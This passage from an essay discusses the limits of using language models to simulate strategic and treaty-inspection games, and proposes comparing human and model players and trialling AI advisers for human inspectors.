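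Using several models helps less than the formula implies, because models are related to one another. The six that Solopova and colleagues tested agreed slightly more with each other than with the students. Even a perfect sample of models would show only how models behave. Drawing a conclusion about states requires two more inferences, from models to people and from people in a game to governments. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which studies repeated contests between models with and without a fixed end, therefore does not claim that its results apply directly to states.

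Researchers can check the first step by having people and models play the same game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of models bargaining over Greenland, made no such comparison but names it as the most useful next test, with people and models given the same instructions and the same eight actions. The proposed treaty game would suit this comparison because it has few moves and a computer draws the evidence. Having a computer draw the evidence also avoids a danger Matlin (2026) raises in *Position*, that a model used as both player and umpire determines both what an actor tries and what happens as a result.

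Models could still save a lot of work before any people play. Running the game thousands of times with models might show that one building is always the safest hiding place, or that the scoring rewards accusing everybody in the first round. It might also reveal ways to cheat that the designers had missed. People could then check each one on its merits, regardless of how often the model had repeated it.

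Matlin argues that such open-ended games should be used today to test AI systems that influence decisions, and that no game run with language models should guide policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. A treaty organisation might well use AI to sort alarms or read a company's code. To test the effect, organisers could give an AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of the human inspectorates and see whether those teams found more covert programmes or merely made more accusations.
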